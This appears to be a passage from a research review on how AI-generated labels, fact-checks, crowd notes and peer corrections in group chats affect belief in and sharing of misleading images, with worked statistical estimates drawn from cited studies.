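In October, "Manipulated" worked better than "AI-generated." "False" had a smaller advantage, which could be chance. In December, "AI-generated" did about as well as "Misleading." The two together did better than either alone, but their combined effect was smaller than the sum of their separate effects (−0.34 instead of −0.44). In the Dutch experiment by Weikmann and colleagues, which also combined the two messages, the effect was too small for a study of that size to detect.

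People seem to have taken "AI-generated" as a judgment about the claim's truth. In December, they rated that label more helpful than "Misleading" for working out whether the content was true. Every picture in these experiments was misleading, so anyone who assumed a labeled post was false was always right.

The banners were also easy to miss, and some participants said they hadn't noticed theirs. Clark and Lewandowsky's warning about the faked confession had a much larger effect, but participants read it on its own before the video started. A screen that hides the picture until the viewer taps it might work better than a banner, though Wittenberg and colleagues note that such screens have drawbacks.

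Adding detail to a label doesn't seem to help. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions*, showed 105 students, nearly all undergraduates, AI images with three kinds of label. The shortest read "AI-generated," a longer one described the image and named the AI model, and the longest added that the image might not represent real events accurately. Students found the longest label the clearest, but it made no difference to how believable they found the images or how willing they were to share them. Every AI image had a label, so the study can't show how any label compares with no label.

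### Belief and sharing

The "AI-generated" label barely changed people's stated willingness to share a post. It lowered willingness by 0.04 standard deviations in October and 0.07 in December, and both differences could be due to chance. The other three October labels clearly reduced willingness to share, by an average of about 0.19 standard deviations. The researchers asked about sharing before belief, so the AI label's small effect wasn't due to people forgetting it.

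One likely reason is embarrassment, since a label of "False" or "Manipulated" implies that the person who shared the post is spreading lies, while "AI-generated" doesn't. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan also suggest in *Implied Authenticity Effect?* (2026) that labels about harm may make sharing more damaging to a person's reputation, but they didn't measure sharing.

Two other studies reached different results on belief and sharing. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports experiments in which 11,044 people evaluated political news posts. Labels reduced both belief and willingness to share, even when the claims were true. *It Works When It Works* reports experiments in which labels on political images led people to think that humans had played a smaller part in making them, but did not affect whether people thought the images were true or would engage with them.

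The results of Wittenberg and colleagues are compatible with both findings on sharing. The true October effect could plausibly be anything from a reduction of 0.15 to an increase of 0.08. The AI label probably reduces sharing slightly, and less than it reduces belief. All of these studies only asked people what they would do.

A label that doesn't affect sharing may suit platforms that only want to tell people how a picture was made. To slow down a false rumor, platforms need a harm label, and someone has to check the claim before attaching one.

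### Trust in pictures without labels

Wittenberg and colleagues showed each person a single post, but people scrolling through a feed see labeled and unlabeled pictures together. In April 2025, Pawelczyk and colleagues tested this situation by showing 877 German Instagram users 12 simulated posts, mostly on politics. Six had news photographs of real events. The other six had pictures made or altered with AI, including one of the boxer Mike Tyson holding a Palestinian flag in the ring after his comeback fight.

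A control group saw no labels. For each person in the other two groups, the researchers randomly chose three of the six AI pictures and labeled them either "AI-generated" or "Misleading." Participants rated whether the event in each picture had really happened, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 (definitely not) to 1 (definitely).

The "AI-generated" label lowered a picture's rating by 0.091, or 0.27 standard deviations, and the "Misleading" label lowered it by 0.093. Pawelczyk and colleagues take this to mean that people treat any label as a general signal to be careful. That may be so, but the two labels were also very similar. Both came with a sentence saying the post contained AI-generated media, and the "Misleading" label added only that it might mislead.

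People who saw labels on some pictures also rated the unlabeled ones 0.019 higher than the control group did, or 0.057 standard deviations. This is called the implied authenticity effect. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues showed a similar effect for fact-checks in 2020, when warnings on some false headlines made people slightly more likely to believe the headlines without warnings. In their first experiment, that increase was about a third as large as the drop in belief in the flagged headlines, compared with about a fifth for the German labels.

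The rise in trust is partly justified. Half of all the pictures in this experiment were real, but among those without a label, two-thirds were (six of nine). Someone who knew these numbers would be right to trust an unlabeled picture more. Most of the extra trust also seems to have gone to real pictures. Ratings rose by 0.024 for the real photographs and by 0.011 for the unlabeled AI pictures. The second increase is too small to distinguish from zero, and the difference between the two could also be chance.

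*It Works When It Works* offers an explanation for such a weak effect on unlabeled fakes. In its follow-up experiment, seeing labeled synthetic images had almost no overall effect on whether people thought later, unlabeled images were made by humans. The labels made unlabeled images seem more authentic but also made people more skeptical in general, and the two effects nearly canceled out.

### How many fakes need a label

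With these figures, it is possible to estimate how many synthetic images need a label before labeling does more good than harm. Let *p* be the share of synthetic images that carry one. The average change in belief across all synthetic images is

*p* × (−0.091) + (1 − *p*) × 0.019

The first part is the drop for labeled images, and the second is the rise for the rest. The two balance when

*p* = 0.019 / (0.019 + 0.091) ≈ 0.17

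so labels reduce average belief in synthetic images only if more than about 17 percent of the images carry one. If 30 percent do, the average change is

0.30 × (−0.091) + 0.70 × 0.019 = −0.027 + 0.013 = −0.014

on the scale from 0 to 1. The result depends on which estimate of the spillover is right, so the table also shows the smaller figure for AI pictures alone:

| Share of synthetic images with a label | Average change if the spillover is 0.019 | Average change if the spillover is 0.011 |
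|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.008 | +0.001 |
| 17% | 0.000 | −0.006 |
| 30% | −0.014 | −0.020 |
| 50% | −0.036 | −0.040 |
| 100% | −0.091 | −0.091 |

Platforms had labeled about a third of the realistic fakes that Rijsbosch and colleagues found, so labeling is probably doing some good on public platforms. But with a spillover of 0.019, labeling a third of fakes achieves only about a fifth of the benefit of labeling them all. The break-even point could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 25 percent, because the spillover could be anywhere from 0.006 to 0.031.

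The spillover probably varies with how many images carry labels, but the calculation assumes that it stays the same. Suppose half of the pictures in a feed are synthetic and platforms never label a real one. If platforms label 10 percent of the synthetic pictures, 53 percent of the unlabeled pictures are real, and if they label 90 percent, 91 percent are. People who notice that labeling has become more thorough should therefore trust unlabeled pictures more, including the few that are synthetic. When labels are very rare, most people may never see one, and the spillover could disappear.

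The average also counts all synthetic images equally, however harmful they are. People who want to deceive others are the least likely to label their pictures, so the unlabeled fakes, which the spillover makes more believable, probably include many of the most harmful ones.

### False stories with real photographs

Most misleading pictures are real photographs with false captions, which AI labels don't cover. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, tested how AI labels affect belief in these too. They recruited 1,354 people, about half in the United States and half in the European Union, and showed each person 24 posts, 12 with AI-generated pictures and 12 with pictures made by humans. In each group, six claims were true and six were false. For each post, people answered a yes-or-no question about the claim.

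About a third of the participants saw no labels, and the others saw "AI-Generated" in the corner of some pictures. These are examples of the four types of post, with the effect of labels on belief:

| Picture | Claim | Example | Belief when labels were in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | False | A migrant mob stormed a hospital in Birmingham, England | Lower |
| AI-generated | True | Lady Gaga will appear in the second season of *Wednesday* | Lower |
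| Human-made | False | People have seen a previously unknown species in Chernobyl | Higher |
| Human-made | True | People tried to save ballots from arson in Vancouver, Washington | No clear change |

People rejected false claims with AI pictures 84.9 percent of the time when the picture had a label and 82.1 percent when it didn't. Among 1,000 people who read such a claim, the label would stop about 28 from believing it, while about 151 would still believe it. The gain may be small partly because the researchers had asked people to look for false claims, so people were already suspicious.

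Höltervennhoff and colleagues considered three ways labels might work. Labels might remind people to think about accuracy, which would improve their judgment of every post, or only of labeled posts. Or people might take a label to mean "false" and its absence to mean "true." The results fit only the third explanation, because labels reduced belief in true and false claims alike when the picture was synthetic. One participant in the researchers' focus groups liked labels because "you don't have to question yourself whether something is real or not."

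Overall, labels made people slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. The researchers measured this with d′ ("d-prime"), which is zero when people believe true and false claims equally often. It was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. For people as skeptical as these participants, that roughly means believing 41 percent of true claims and 24 percent of false ones without labels, and 40 percent and 25 percent with them. Chance alone would produce a drop at least this large about one time in twenty.

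The experiment gave all four types of post equal weight, but they aren't equally common. True news with a realistic AI picture is still so rare that the researchers couldn't find enough examples and instead rewrote the captions of false posts to make them true. False claims with real photographs are common, so the extra belief in them is the more worrying side effect.

The break-even point applies to any set of misleading pictures. Among the misleading images that Chrysidis and colleagues collected from X, about 16 percent were synthetic. If the spillover of 0.019 also applies to miscaptioned and edited photographs, labeling every synthetic image would leave average belief in misleading pictures almost unchanged, at +0.001. Labeling only a third of the synthetic images would raise average belief by about 0.013. This estimate is rough because nobody has measured the spillover for miscaptioned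 photographs on the same scale, and because it counts every picture equally, although synthetic ones tend to be more popular. But the estimate suggests that a platform could label synthetic images very well and still not reduce belief in misleading pictures overall.

### When the label is wrong

For some of the people who saw labels, Höltervennhoff and colleagues left the AI label off a third of the AI pictures and put it on a third of the human-made pictures.

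People who saw some wrong or missing labels were worse than people who saw only correct labels at rejecting false claims with AI pictures, but better at accepting true ones. They seem to have kept following the labels, which would make them more likely to believe claims whose AI pictures had no label. Wrong labels on human-made pictures made no detectable difference, but each person saw only four of them, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect.

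People who saw some incorrect labels were no worse at telling true claims from false ones than people who saw only correct labels. This isn't reassuring, because the correct labels hadn't helped either. An AI label that is correct about the picture gives no direct information about the claim.

People also had trouble noticing the errors. Afterward, 72 percent of those who had seen wrong labels thought some AI pictures had lacked a label, but so did 67 percent of those whose labels were all correct. The question may have suggested this to them. Most participants expected people to lose trust in a labeling system once they noticed mistakes, even rare ones. Asked which mistake was worse, 48 percent called them equally bad, 34 percent chose missing labels and 17 percent chose labels on real photographs.

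In a neighborhood group, labeling a real photograph as AI-generated could be more dangerous than leaving a synthetic one unlabeled, because it gives people a reason to ignore a true warning.

Even a correct label can mislead when AI played only a small part. For *Unspectacular Feed*, LeeYouk (2026) interviewed a creator who had used AI to fit magazine images to a page layout but hadn't disclosed it, fearing that viewers would assume AI had generated the whole post and scroll past. If people read "AI-generated" as "false," honest users have a reason to leave the label off, and fewer synthetic images will carry one.

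### Why labels on text work differently

Labels on written arguments seem to have less effect on what people conclude. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports an experiment in which Americans read a short argument about a policy, such as paying salaries to college athletes. The arguments moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. This shift did not differ significantly between arguments labeled as written by an AI, arguments labeled as written by a human expert, and arguments with no label. According to Hedrih's *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (2026), the experiment had 1,601 participants, and 92 percent of those who saw a label believed it.

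Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, gave 3,861 British adults a news article about a universal basic income. An AI label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale but didn't change support for the policy. The Debrief describes a study of science posts in which AI labels could make misinformation seem more credible and correct information less credible.

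The strength of an argument for paying athletes depends on its reasons, not on who wrote it. A photograph is evidence because a camera recorded the scene, so learning that an image is AI-generated should matter much more than learning that an argument is. This suggests that labels should work best on pictures used as evidence, such as the one of the damaged bridge, and worst on illustrations. None of the experiments on images compared the two kinds of picture.

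### Labels in a group chat

The image experiments differed from a family chat in several ways. Pawelczyk and colleagues and Höltervennhoff and colleagues both blurred the name and profile picture of whoever had posted, so participants could judge only by the picture, the caption and any label, whereas members of a chat know the sender. A label might have less effect in a chat when a trusted relative vouches for the picture, or more if it gives someone who doubts the picture a polite way to object.

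The participants were also younger than the members of many families. The average age in the German sample was 31, and only 4 of the 877 people were 65 or older. Older participants tended to rate the AI pictures as more authentic, even after the researchers accounted for internet skills. All of the measured effects are short-term. Wittenberg and colleagues measured belief minutes after people first saw a label, and they cite research suggesting that warnings may lose their effect as people get used to them.

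Labels could influence closed groups mainly through the implied authenticity effect. A picture usually loses its label when someone shares it in a chat, so the label can't lower belief there. But someone who sees AI labels on Instagram every day may come to expect them, and may trust a picture on WhatsApp more because it doesn't have one. Nobody has tested whether expectations formed on one app affect trust on another. If they do, labels on public platforms could make fakes in private groups slightly more convincing.

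## Do fact-checks and crowd notes work on fake images, and do they come in time?

Fact-checks and crowd notes seem to reduce belief in fake images slightly. After X displays a crowd note under a misleading post, people repost it about half as often. But X never displays a note on most of the posts that users flag, and the notes it does display usually appear after most of the sharing has happened.

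### The same correction from three sources

In their Dutch experiment, Weikmann and colleagues gave an AI label, a fact-check and a crowd note the same message to test whether it matters who makes the correction. These are the average ratings on a seven-point scale, with each notice's effect in standard deviations in parentheses:

| Named source | Credibility of the picture | Belief in the claim |
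|---|---|---|
| No notice | 3.72 | 3.07 |
| AI label | 3.50 (−0.13) | 2.84 (−0.11) |
| Fact-checkers | 3.46 (−0.16) | 2.76 (−0.15) |
| Crowd note | 3.33 (−0.23) | 2.69 (−0.19) |

Every notice lowered ratings of both belief and credibility, and the crowd note lowered them most. But neither set of differences was statistically significant. Chance alone would produce credibility differences that large about 7 times in 100. Weikmann and colleagues describe the overall result as a null finding.

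### Why "not significant" doesn't mean "no effect"

In the Dutch study, the AI label lowered the picture's credibility by 0.13 standard deviations. In the larger American study by Wittenberg and colleagues, the words "AI-generated" lowered belief by a similar amount, 0.14, though that figure is for the claim rather than the picture. The Dutch result is about what we should expect if labels have a small effect.

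An experiment of this size would usually miss such an effect. Each group had about 255 people, so the measured gap between two groups has a standard error of

√(2 / 255) ≈ 0.089

and it must reach about 1.96 × 0.089 ≈ 0.17 standard deviations to count as significant. A true effect of 0.13 is below that threshold, so the experiment could detect it only if chance made the measured gap larger than the true one. That would happen about 31 percent of the time. To detect the effect four times out of five, the researchers would have needed about 930 people per group.

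Weikmann and colleagues had calculated that 235 people per group would give them a 90 percent chance of detecting an effect. If all three notices worked equally well, that would be enough people to detect an effect of about 0.28, roughly twice what they found.

The three notices carried the same message, so it is also reasonable to combine them. The roughly 763 people who saw any notice rated their belief at 2.76 on average, against 3.07 for those who saw none, a gap of about 0.16 standard deviations. Chance would produce a gap that large only about 3 times in 100, so a short correction probably does lower belief in a claim that comes with a synthetic image. The experiment can't show that one source works better than another overall, because the differences among the three notices are even smaller.

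### Immigration and climate change

Almost all of the crowd note's effect came from posts about immigration, where it lowered belief in the claim by 0.37 standard deviations. On the other topic, climate change, the published averages imply that belief was about 2.8 with or without the note. The climate posts exaggerated a real problem. Weikmann and colleagues suggest that the notices had less to correct because some posts contained elements of truth, such as forest fires, which do occur in the Netherlands.

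The crowd note lowered the credibility of the immigration pictures most among people with strong anti-immigration views. Participants had rated their attitudes to immigration on a seven-point scale beforehand. Without a notice, each extra point of hostility raised the picture's credibility by about 0.55 points, compared with about 0.26 with a crowd note.

One explanation is that people hostile to immigration believed the pictures more to begin with, which left more room for correction. They may also prefer corrections from other users to those from institutions, since the crowd note worked better among people who distrusted fact-checkers. But Weikmann and colleagues tested many combinations of notice, topic and attitude, and a few would look significant by chance. Participants who saw the crowd note were also the least likely to remember correctly where the correction came from, which makes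 it less likely that the source explains the result. An American study that Weikmann and colleagues cite, on false text posts about Covid, found that crowd notes were particularly ineffective for people on the political right.

The best correction may depend on whether the rumor is positive or negative. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (Borenstein, Warren et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which crowd notes and links to related news articles both reduced belief in rumors, but notes worked better on positive rumors and articles on negative ones. If that holds generally, articles may be more useful against the warnings about crime and danger that neighborhood groups tend to share.

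An earlier study, *This photograph has been altered* (Shen, Kasra and O'Brien, 2021), found a much larger effect with a blunter notice. The researchers showed 2,440 people edited news photographs, and some of them also saw a dial that read "Altered" and described the picture as "fake and manipulated." Those who saw the dial rated the pictures' credibility at 2.53 out of 5, compared with 3.69 for those who didn't. Whether the verdict was attributed to experts, software or other internet users made no clear difference overall.

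The wording probably explains part of the gap between the two studies. Ratings of Shen and colleagues' pictures also started well above the middle of the scale, while ratings of the Dutch pictures started slightly below it and had less room to fall. The dial worked equally well whether people saw it with the picture or a few minutes after first rating the picture. So a late notice can still change someone's mind about a picture, if the person sees the notice.

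### Waiting for a crowd note

Many people never see a crowd note, because it takes hours for anyone to write one and longer for X to display it. In Chrysidis and colleagues' collection of flagged posts, the median time from post to first note was 11.7 hours for synthetic images, 9.4 hours for miscaptioned images and 8.5 hours for edited ones. After the Lancashire earthquake, trains were running again in less than three hours, more than eight hours before a typical first note on the bridge picture would have been written.

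Synthetic images may take longer to correct because skeptical users have no original photograph to find. They also draw more likes and fewer replies, so there may be fewer arguments that prompt someone to write a note.

Raters from different political camps must then agree on the note. Of the synthetic images with at least one note, 30.5 percent had a note that raters agreed on, compared with 28.4 percent of miscaptioned images. These figures overstate how many posts got a visible correction, because raters can also agree that a note is unhelpful. Chrysidis and colleagues conclude that people reach agreement faster on AI material once someone flags it, but they counted how many notes it took, not how many hours. The advantage was also clear only for videos, where 36 percent of AI posts reached agreement.

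Most notes fail because too few people rate them. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, explains how X's main scoring model works. It treats each rating as the sum of four parts:

- the average rating across all notes
- how generous this rater usually is
- how well the rater's viewpoint, inferred from past ratings, matches the note's
- how helpful the note is to people in general

Only the last part counts toward publication, so a note that appeals to one political side gets little credit for that side's approval. To estimate it, the model removes the other three parts from each rating, averages what remains, and reduces the average when there are few ratings:

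score = average × *k* / (*k* + 9)

Here *k* is the number of ratings. The formula treats every note as if nine more people had given it zero. To be published, a note needs a score of at least 0.40, so its average rating has to reach 0.76 with 10 ratings, 0.47 with 50 and 0.42 with 200.

This makes it harder for a few friends to get a note published, but it also holds back good notes. When Laprevotte reconstructed the model, about a third of the waiting notes that met every other requirement already had a high enough average and lacked only ratings. Among those at least six months old, 44 percent had received no further ratings from qualified raters after the first day. X published 91,670 of the 857,256 notes that people and AI tools wrote between November 2025 and August 2026, or about 11 percent. Meta, which uses a similar system, reported publishing 6 percent.

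Local rumors are probably less likely than average to be corrected. A fake picture of a small town's bridge may alarm everyone there but reach too few raters for X to publish a note.

### How much sharing comes first

The damage done before a note appears depends on how fast a post spreads. Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, measured this for posts that eventually got a visible note. On average, such a post received half of its first 36 hours' reposts within 6.25 hours. If the number of reposts still to come halves every 6.25 hours, the share that has already happened after *t* hours is

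1 − 0.5^(*t* / 6.25)

This gives 73 percent at 11.7 hours, when someone writes the first note on a typical synthetic image, and 65 percent at 9.4 hours, when someone writes the first note on a miscaptioned one. But readers can't see a note until X displays it, which took a median of 18.1 hours in the same study, and by then the figure is 87 percent.

Views of ordinary posts fade faster. Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan (2023), in *The Half-Life of a Tweet*, found that the median post got half of its first day's views within about 80 minutes. But most of those posts had only a handful of views, and flagged posts are usually much more popular.

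The formula is also too pessimistic, because popular posts don't fade so steadily. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, measured the effect of notes on real posts, and we can use their results to work out how much sharing happened before the notes appeared.

### What happens after X displays a note

Slaughter and colleagues tracked 40,078 posts from spring 2023 for which someone had proposed a note, recording their reposts, likes, replies and views every five minutes. X displayed notes on 6,757 of them. The researchers compared each of these with a mix of posts whose notes X never displayed, weighted so that the mix's engagement had grown in the same way as the noted post's until the note appeared. They used any later difference to estimate the note's effect. As a check, they repeated the analysis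 as if each note had appeared an hour earlier, and found no effect in that hour.

Over the 48 hours after a note appeared, posts gained 46.1 percent fewer reposts, 44.1 percent fewer likes, 21.9 percent fewer replies and 13.5 percent fewer views than they would have without it. Counting everything from the moment of posting, reposts fell by only 11.6 percent and views by 5.5 percent. The two sets of figures are related by

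total reduction = share still to come × reduction in that share

so for reposts the share still to come was 11.6 / 46.1 ≈ 25 percent. About 75 percent of the reposts, and 59 percent of the views, had happened before the note appeared. The same calculation works for notes that appeared at different speeds:

| When the note appeared | Reduction in later reposts | Reduction in total reposts | Reposts that came first |
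|---|---|---|---|
| Within 12 hours | 49.6% | 24.9% | 50% |
| 12 to 23 hours | 44.1% | 12.3% | 72% |
| 23 to 47 hours | 38.8% | 4.3% | 89% |
| After 47 hours | 6.2% | 0.1% | 98% |

Posts that got a note after 47 hours then received 13.6 percent more new views and 27 percent more new replies than expected. A very late note may bring attention back to a post that people had stopped looking at.

Notes reduced later reposts more for posts with a single image (50.7 percent) than for posts with only text (37.9 percent). Complaints about altered media were associated with some of the largest reductions. The images may not be the cause, since these comparisons are between different kinds of posts. However, Chuai and colleagues also found a larger effect for posts with media.

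Their 2024 study instead matched posts with visible notes to similar posts without them, and found that notes reduced later reposts by 62 percent. X also ran a randomized test, in which people who saw notes were 25 to 34 percent less likely to like or repost a misleading post. That test supports the other two studies, which couldn't randomly assign notes and may have compared obvious falsehoods with more debatable ones.

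People may repost less because they no longer believe the claim or because they don't want others to see them endorsing it. According to Slaughter and colleagues, an internal analysis at X found that notes also made users less likely to agree with the post. Authors also respond to notes by deleting posts. In Chuai and colleagues' data, 17.3 percent of the posts with a visible note were later deleted, compared with 9.8 percent of the others. But authors don't seem to become more careful, according to *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026), which compared authors whose posts got a visible note with similar authors whose posts had notes that stayed hidden.

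Notes also shortened repost chains, in which one person reposts from another, by more than the drop in total reposts would explain. Slaughter and colleagues infer that notes have less effect on people who get a post directly from its author than on people further along the chain. People close to the author may share the author's views or feel some loyalty. If so, notes would have less effect among friends than their effect on strangers suggests.

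### Why an early study found no effect

Some of the same researchers had earlier found no evidence that crowd notes reduced engagement. Chuai, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?*, compared posts from before and after X made notes visible to the public, first in the United States in October 2022 and then worldwide that December. After the change, posts that earned a helpful note got no fewer retweets or likes, relative to posts that didn't earn one.

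That study had only each post's final totals, not a record of how they grew. If 90 percent of a post's reposts come before the note and the note halves the rest, the total falls by 5 percent. Such a small change is hard to detect when some posts get a few dozen reposts and others get thousands. Notes were also slower then. Even after the American launch, people took about three days on average to write one.

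Notes may have been less effective at first. Chuai and colleagues (2024) estimated that notes reduced later reposts by about 25 percent in each of the first two months and by about 70 percent after 21 months. The early and later findings are therefore compatible, especially since a note can greatly reduce the sharing that follows it and still barely change how many people a false post reaches.

### Getting notes out faster

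Professional fact-checkers are usually slower than crowds. Laprevotte cites a study of the 2022 American midterm elections in which the median fact-check came four days after a false story first appeared. Fact-checks can still help with stories that keep coming back, and crowd notes often cite them. X also automatically attaches an existing note to other posts that contain the same image, so later posts of that image can get a note sooner.

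The largest recent change is that AI now writes many of the notes. X has let outside developers run AI note writers since September 2025, and its own team operates the biggest one. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that X's writer produced 52 percent of the notes published in June 2026. The number of notes published daily rose by 86 percent in the year after AI writers arrived. When X's writer and someone else both proposed a note on a post, X's writer was first 60 percent of the time.

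X introduced Collaborative Notes in February 2026, in which its Grok model drafts a note and users refine it, according to *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026).

AI note writers can't remove all of the delay. They choose from lists of posts that users have questioned, and the median post was about three hours old when it reached the longest list. A note then effectively needs at least 10 ratings from people before X will publish it. The X writer also skips many posts that seem unlikely to attract enough raters, which would rule out many local rumors. If its note argues that a picture is out of context, the writer checks that the source shows exactly the same picture. That check suits miscaptioned photographs but not wholly synthetic images, which have no original to match.

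Publishing notes on fewer ratings would save some time but make the system easier to manipulate. Laprevotte tested a rule that publishes a note once its ratings are at least as strong as those behind several notes that X has already published. On past data, the rule added 35,945 notes, and it published the notes that X also published a median of 0.9 hours earlier. But five established accounts working together could get 17.7 percent of the notes they targeted published, compared with 4 percent under X's current system. In a heated local dispute, a small group could exploit the rule to attach a misleading note to a true post.

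### Adding a picture to the correction

Realistic pictures make rumors more believable, and *Pictures Are Not Always Worth a Thousand Words* (Whitehead, Davis and colleagues, 2025) tested whether pictures also make corrections more effective. Its six experiments mainly used common mistakes about science, such as the belief that encephalitis is an inflammation of the liver. People rated how true each claim was, read a correction and later rated the claim again. Some corrections were only text, while others added a picture of the mistake (a liver) or of the right answer (a brain), sometimes with a red X or a green checkmark.

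The text worked well, and the pictures added nothing, whether people re-rated the claims within minutes or up to two weeks later. Showing the mistake did no harm. That is mildly reassuring for someone who wants to repost a fake picture with a red X over it, but a drawing of a liver is much less persuasive than a realistic photograph of a ruined bridge.

In *Data Visualization or Visual Exemplars?*, Sun, Shen and colleagues tested corrections of health misinformation on 1,751 people. They added AI-generated infographics to some corrections and AI-generated "visual exemplars," pictures that illustrate the message with an example, to others. The exemplars reduced false beliefs slightly more than text alone, mainly because people felt less resistance to the correction, while the infographics didn't help.

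The two results may not conflict. Whitehead and colleagues planned their first experiment to detect effects of about 0.2 standard deviations, so they could have missed a smaller benefit. People may also resent a correction about their health more than one about encephalitis, which would make it harder for a picture to help.

Neither study tested a picture that disproves the claim. After the Lancashire earthquake, someone living nearby could have posted a new photograph of Carlisle Bridge with its wall intact, long before a typical crowd note appeared. Unlike the pictures of livers and brains, it would have been evidence of the bridge's condition. But people who know that such pictures are easy to fake would have to decide whether to believe this one too, and that depends largely on how much they trust the person who took it.

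## Do corrections work inside closed groups?

A correction from another member probably lowers belief in a rumor a little, and people are more willing to share a correction when it comes from someone close to them. But members of closed groups rarely correct one another, and nobody seems to have tested corrections of synthetic images inside real private groups. The evidence comes mostly from surveys that imitate chats, along with a few field experiments that changed what people received on WhatsApp.

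### Who speaks up

On X, a stranger can write a crowd note under a fake picture. Outsiders can't correct one in a WhatsApp group because they never see it. WhatsApp does take some steps that don't require reading messages, such as labeling highly forwarded messages and limiting forwarding and group size (*WhatsApp Tiplines and Multilingual Claims in the 2021 Indian Assembly Elections*, 2025). These steps may slow a rumor down, but they don't tell anyone whether it is true, so the group's members are left to correct it.

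Members of closed groups seldom correct false messages. Garimella and colleagues looked for corrections in the private groups they studied in India, Indonesia and Colombia. Among 275 false viral messages, they mention only one rebuttal for India and Indonesia, and they describe only a handful of corrections in the whole collection. Fact-checkers had already debunked 97 of the 275. One message claimed that a college student had died after eating instant noodles for dinner and then chocolate. Indonesia's Communication Agency had declared the story false, but people kept forwarding it and nobody in the groups objected.

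The study may have missed some corrections. It covered only the ten messages before and after each viral message, so it would have missed a reply posted the next morning in a busy group, a private message to the sender, or a remark made in person. Even so, corrections can't have been common in the groups themselves.

Garimella and colleagues call the silence "passive acceptance," but silent members may doubt a story and want to avoid a quarrel. For *Understanding Misinformation on Mobile Instant Messengers (MIMs) in Developing Countries* (2020), Pasquetto, Jahani and colleagues interviewed 60 people in India and Nigeria. Nearly all said they were willing to check doubtful messages, but few could describe a recent time when they had. Most would correct only a close friend and felt it wasn't their place to correct anyone else. Some Nigerians said their culture discourages correcting older people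 or people of higher status. One interviewee thought that people who share fake news know what they are doing, and that anyone who corrected them would "simply look naive." The researchers identified only four people who routinely corrected others, although they had recruited half the interviewees from a list of journalists and fact-checkers.

Only the person who corrects a relative risks a quarrel, but everyone in the group benefits, so each member has a reason to wait for somebody else to do it. Close ties can make this worse. Andrew Chadwick's *Misinformation Rules!?*, a summary of research on personal messaging, explains that trust in small groups depends more on kinship and friendship than on whether anyone can check a claim, which makes false claims emotionally harder to challenge. Some groups respond by adopting rules against misinformation. A rule that everyone must say where a picture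 came from would let a niece question her uncle's picture without accusing him of anything.

### What silence tells the other members

How much members should read into silence depends on how often doubters speak up. Suppose a fake picture of a local bridge reaches a group of 30, and ten members notice something wrong with it. If each of the ten has a 3 percent chance of saying so, the chance that nobody does is

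0.97^10 ≈ 0.74

If nobody would object to a genuine picture, a member who thought the picture had a 50 percent chance of being real should raise that only to 1 / (1 + 0.74), or about 58 percent, after hearing no objections. If each doubter instead has a 30 percent chance of speaking up, the chance of silence when the picture is fake is 0.7^10, or about 0.03, and the same member could be 97 percent sure it is real.

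People who belong to the first kind of group but think they belong to the second will assume that "someone would have said something" and treat silence as strong evidence that the picture is real, when it is very weak evidence. A single objection prevents this mistake, even if it persuades nobody that the picture is fake.

### Short replies from strangers

The most encouraging experiment is from India. *"I Don't Think That's True, Bro!"* (Badrinathan and Chauchard, 2024) tested peer corrections on about 5,100 people online. The corrections substantially reduced belief in false claims, including claims closely tied to group identity, and political loyalties didn't systematically weaken the effect.

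An early version of the research tested how much evidence a correction needs. According to the Indian news site Scroll.in, participants read WhatsApp threads on subjects such as politics, health and sports, where one user replied to a false claim. The replies cited one of five sources: two fact-checking sites, the *Times of India*, Facebook or WhatsApp. The choice of source made little difference. Chowdhury (2020) reports in *How To Be A Fact Checking Warrior On WhatsApp?* that a peer expressing doubt was enough to lower belief.

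Badrinathan and Chauchard also worked with Niloufer Siddiqui to study rumors that provoke mob attacks in India and Pakistan. Political Science Now's *Rumor Has It* reports that corrections made the rumors less credible and reduced support for vigilante violence in both countries. This finding is relevant to pictures that accuse a neighbor of wrongdoing, but people who oppose violence in a survey may behave differently in a crowd.

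A later experiment in three countries found much smaller effects on belief. In *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation*, Altay, Andı and colleagues (2025), who include Badrinathan, surveyed 1,000 people each in Britain, Brazil and India in March 2021. Everyone saw nine real Facebook posts about Covid, six of them false. One group saw no corrections. In another, a user's short comment under four of the false posts said that they were false. A third group saw similar comments with a link to a fact-check by a news organization, such as the BBC or Reuters. People rated the accuracy of each claim from 0 to 3. This is how much the comments changed belief in false claims:

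| Country | Belief with no correction | Short comment | Comment with fact-check link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | about 0.85 | −0.01 (−1%) | −0.07 (−8%) |
| Brazil | about 1.4 | −0.08 (−6%) | −0.10 (−7%) |
| India | about 1.5 | −0.08 (−5%) | −0.16 (−11%) |

(The figures for no correction follow from the published percentages.)

Only the Indian result for comments with links was statistically significant. The effects on willingness to share the posts were similar, ranging from −0.01 to −0.17. But all twelve estimates were below zero, which suggests that the comments had some effect. Averaged over the three countries, a short comment lowered belief by about 0.06 points and a comment with a link by about 0.11. The 0.06 could be due to chance, but the 0.11 is unlikely to be, since it is more than three standard errors from zero, judging by the published p-values.

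Comments with a link to a fact-check lowered belief more than comments without one in all three countries, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Chance alone would produce a gap of that size about one time in ten. Participants saw a preview with the fact-check's title and source but couldn't click on it. A link takes seconds to add, so a group member who has one might as well include it.

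### Why the two experiments disagree

Corrections had small effects partly because some participants barely believed the claims to begin with. The British participants rated the false claims below "not very accurate" before anyone corrected them, so a correction could lower their belief only slightly. That doesn't explain the result in India, where belief was higher and the effect of a short comment was still only 5 percent.

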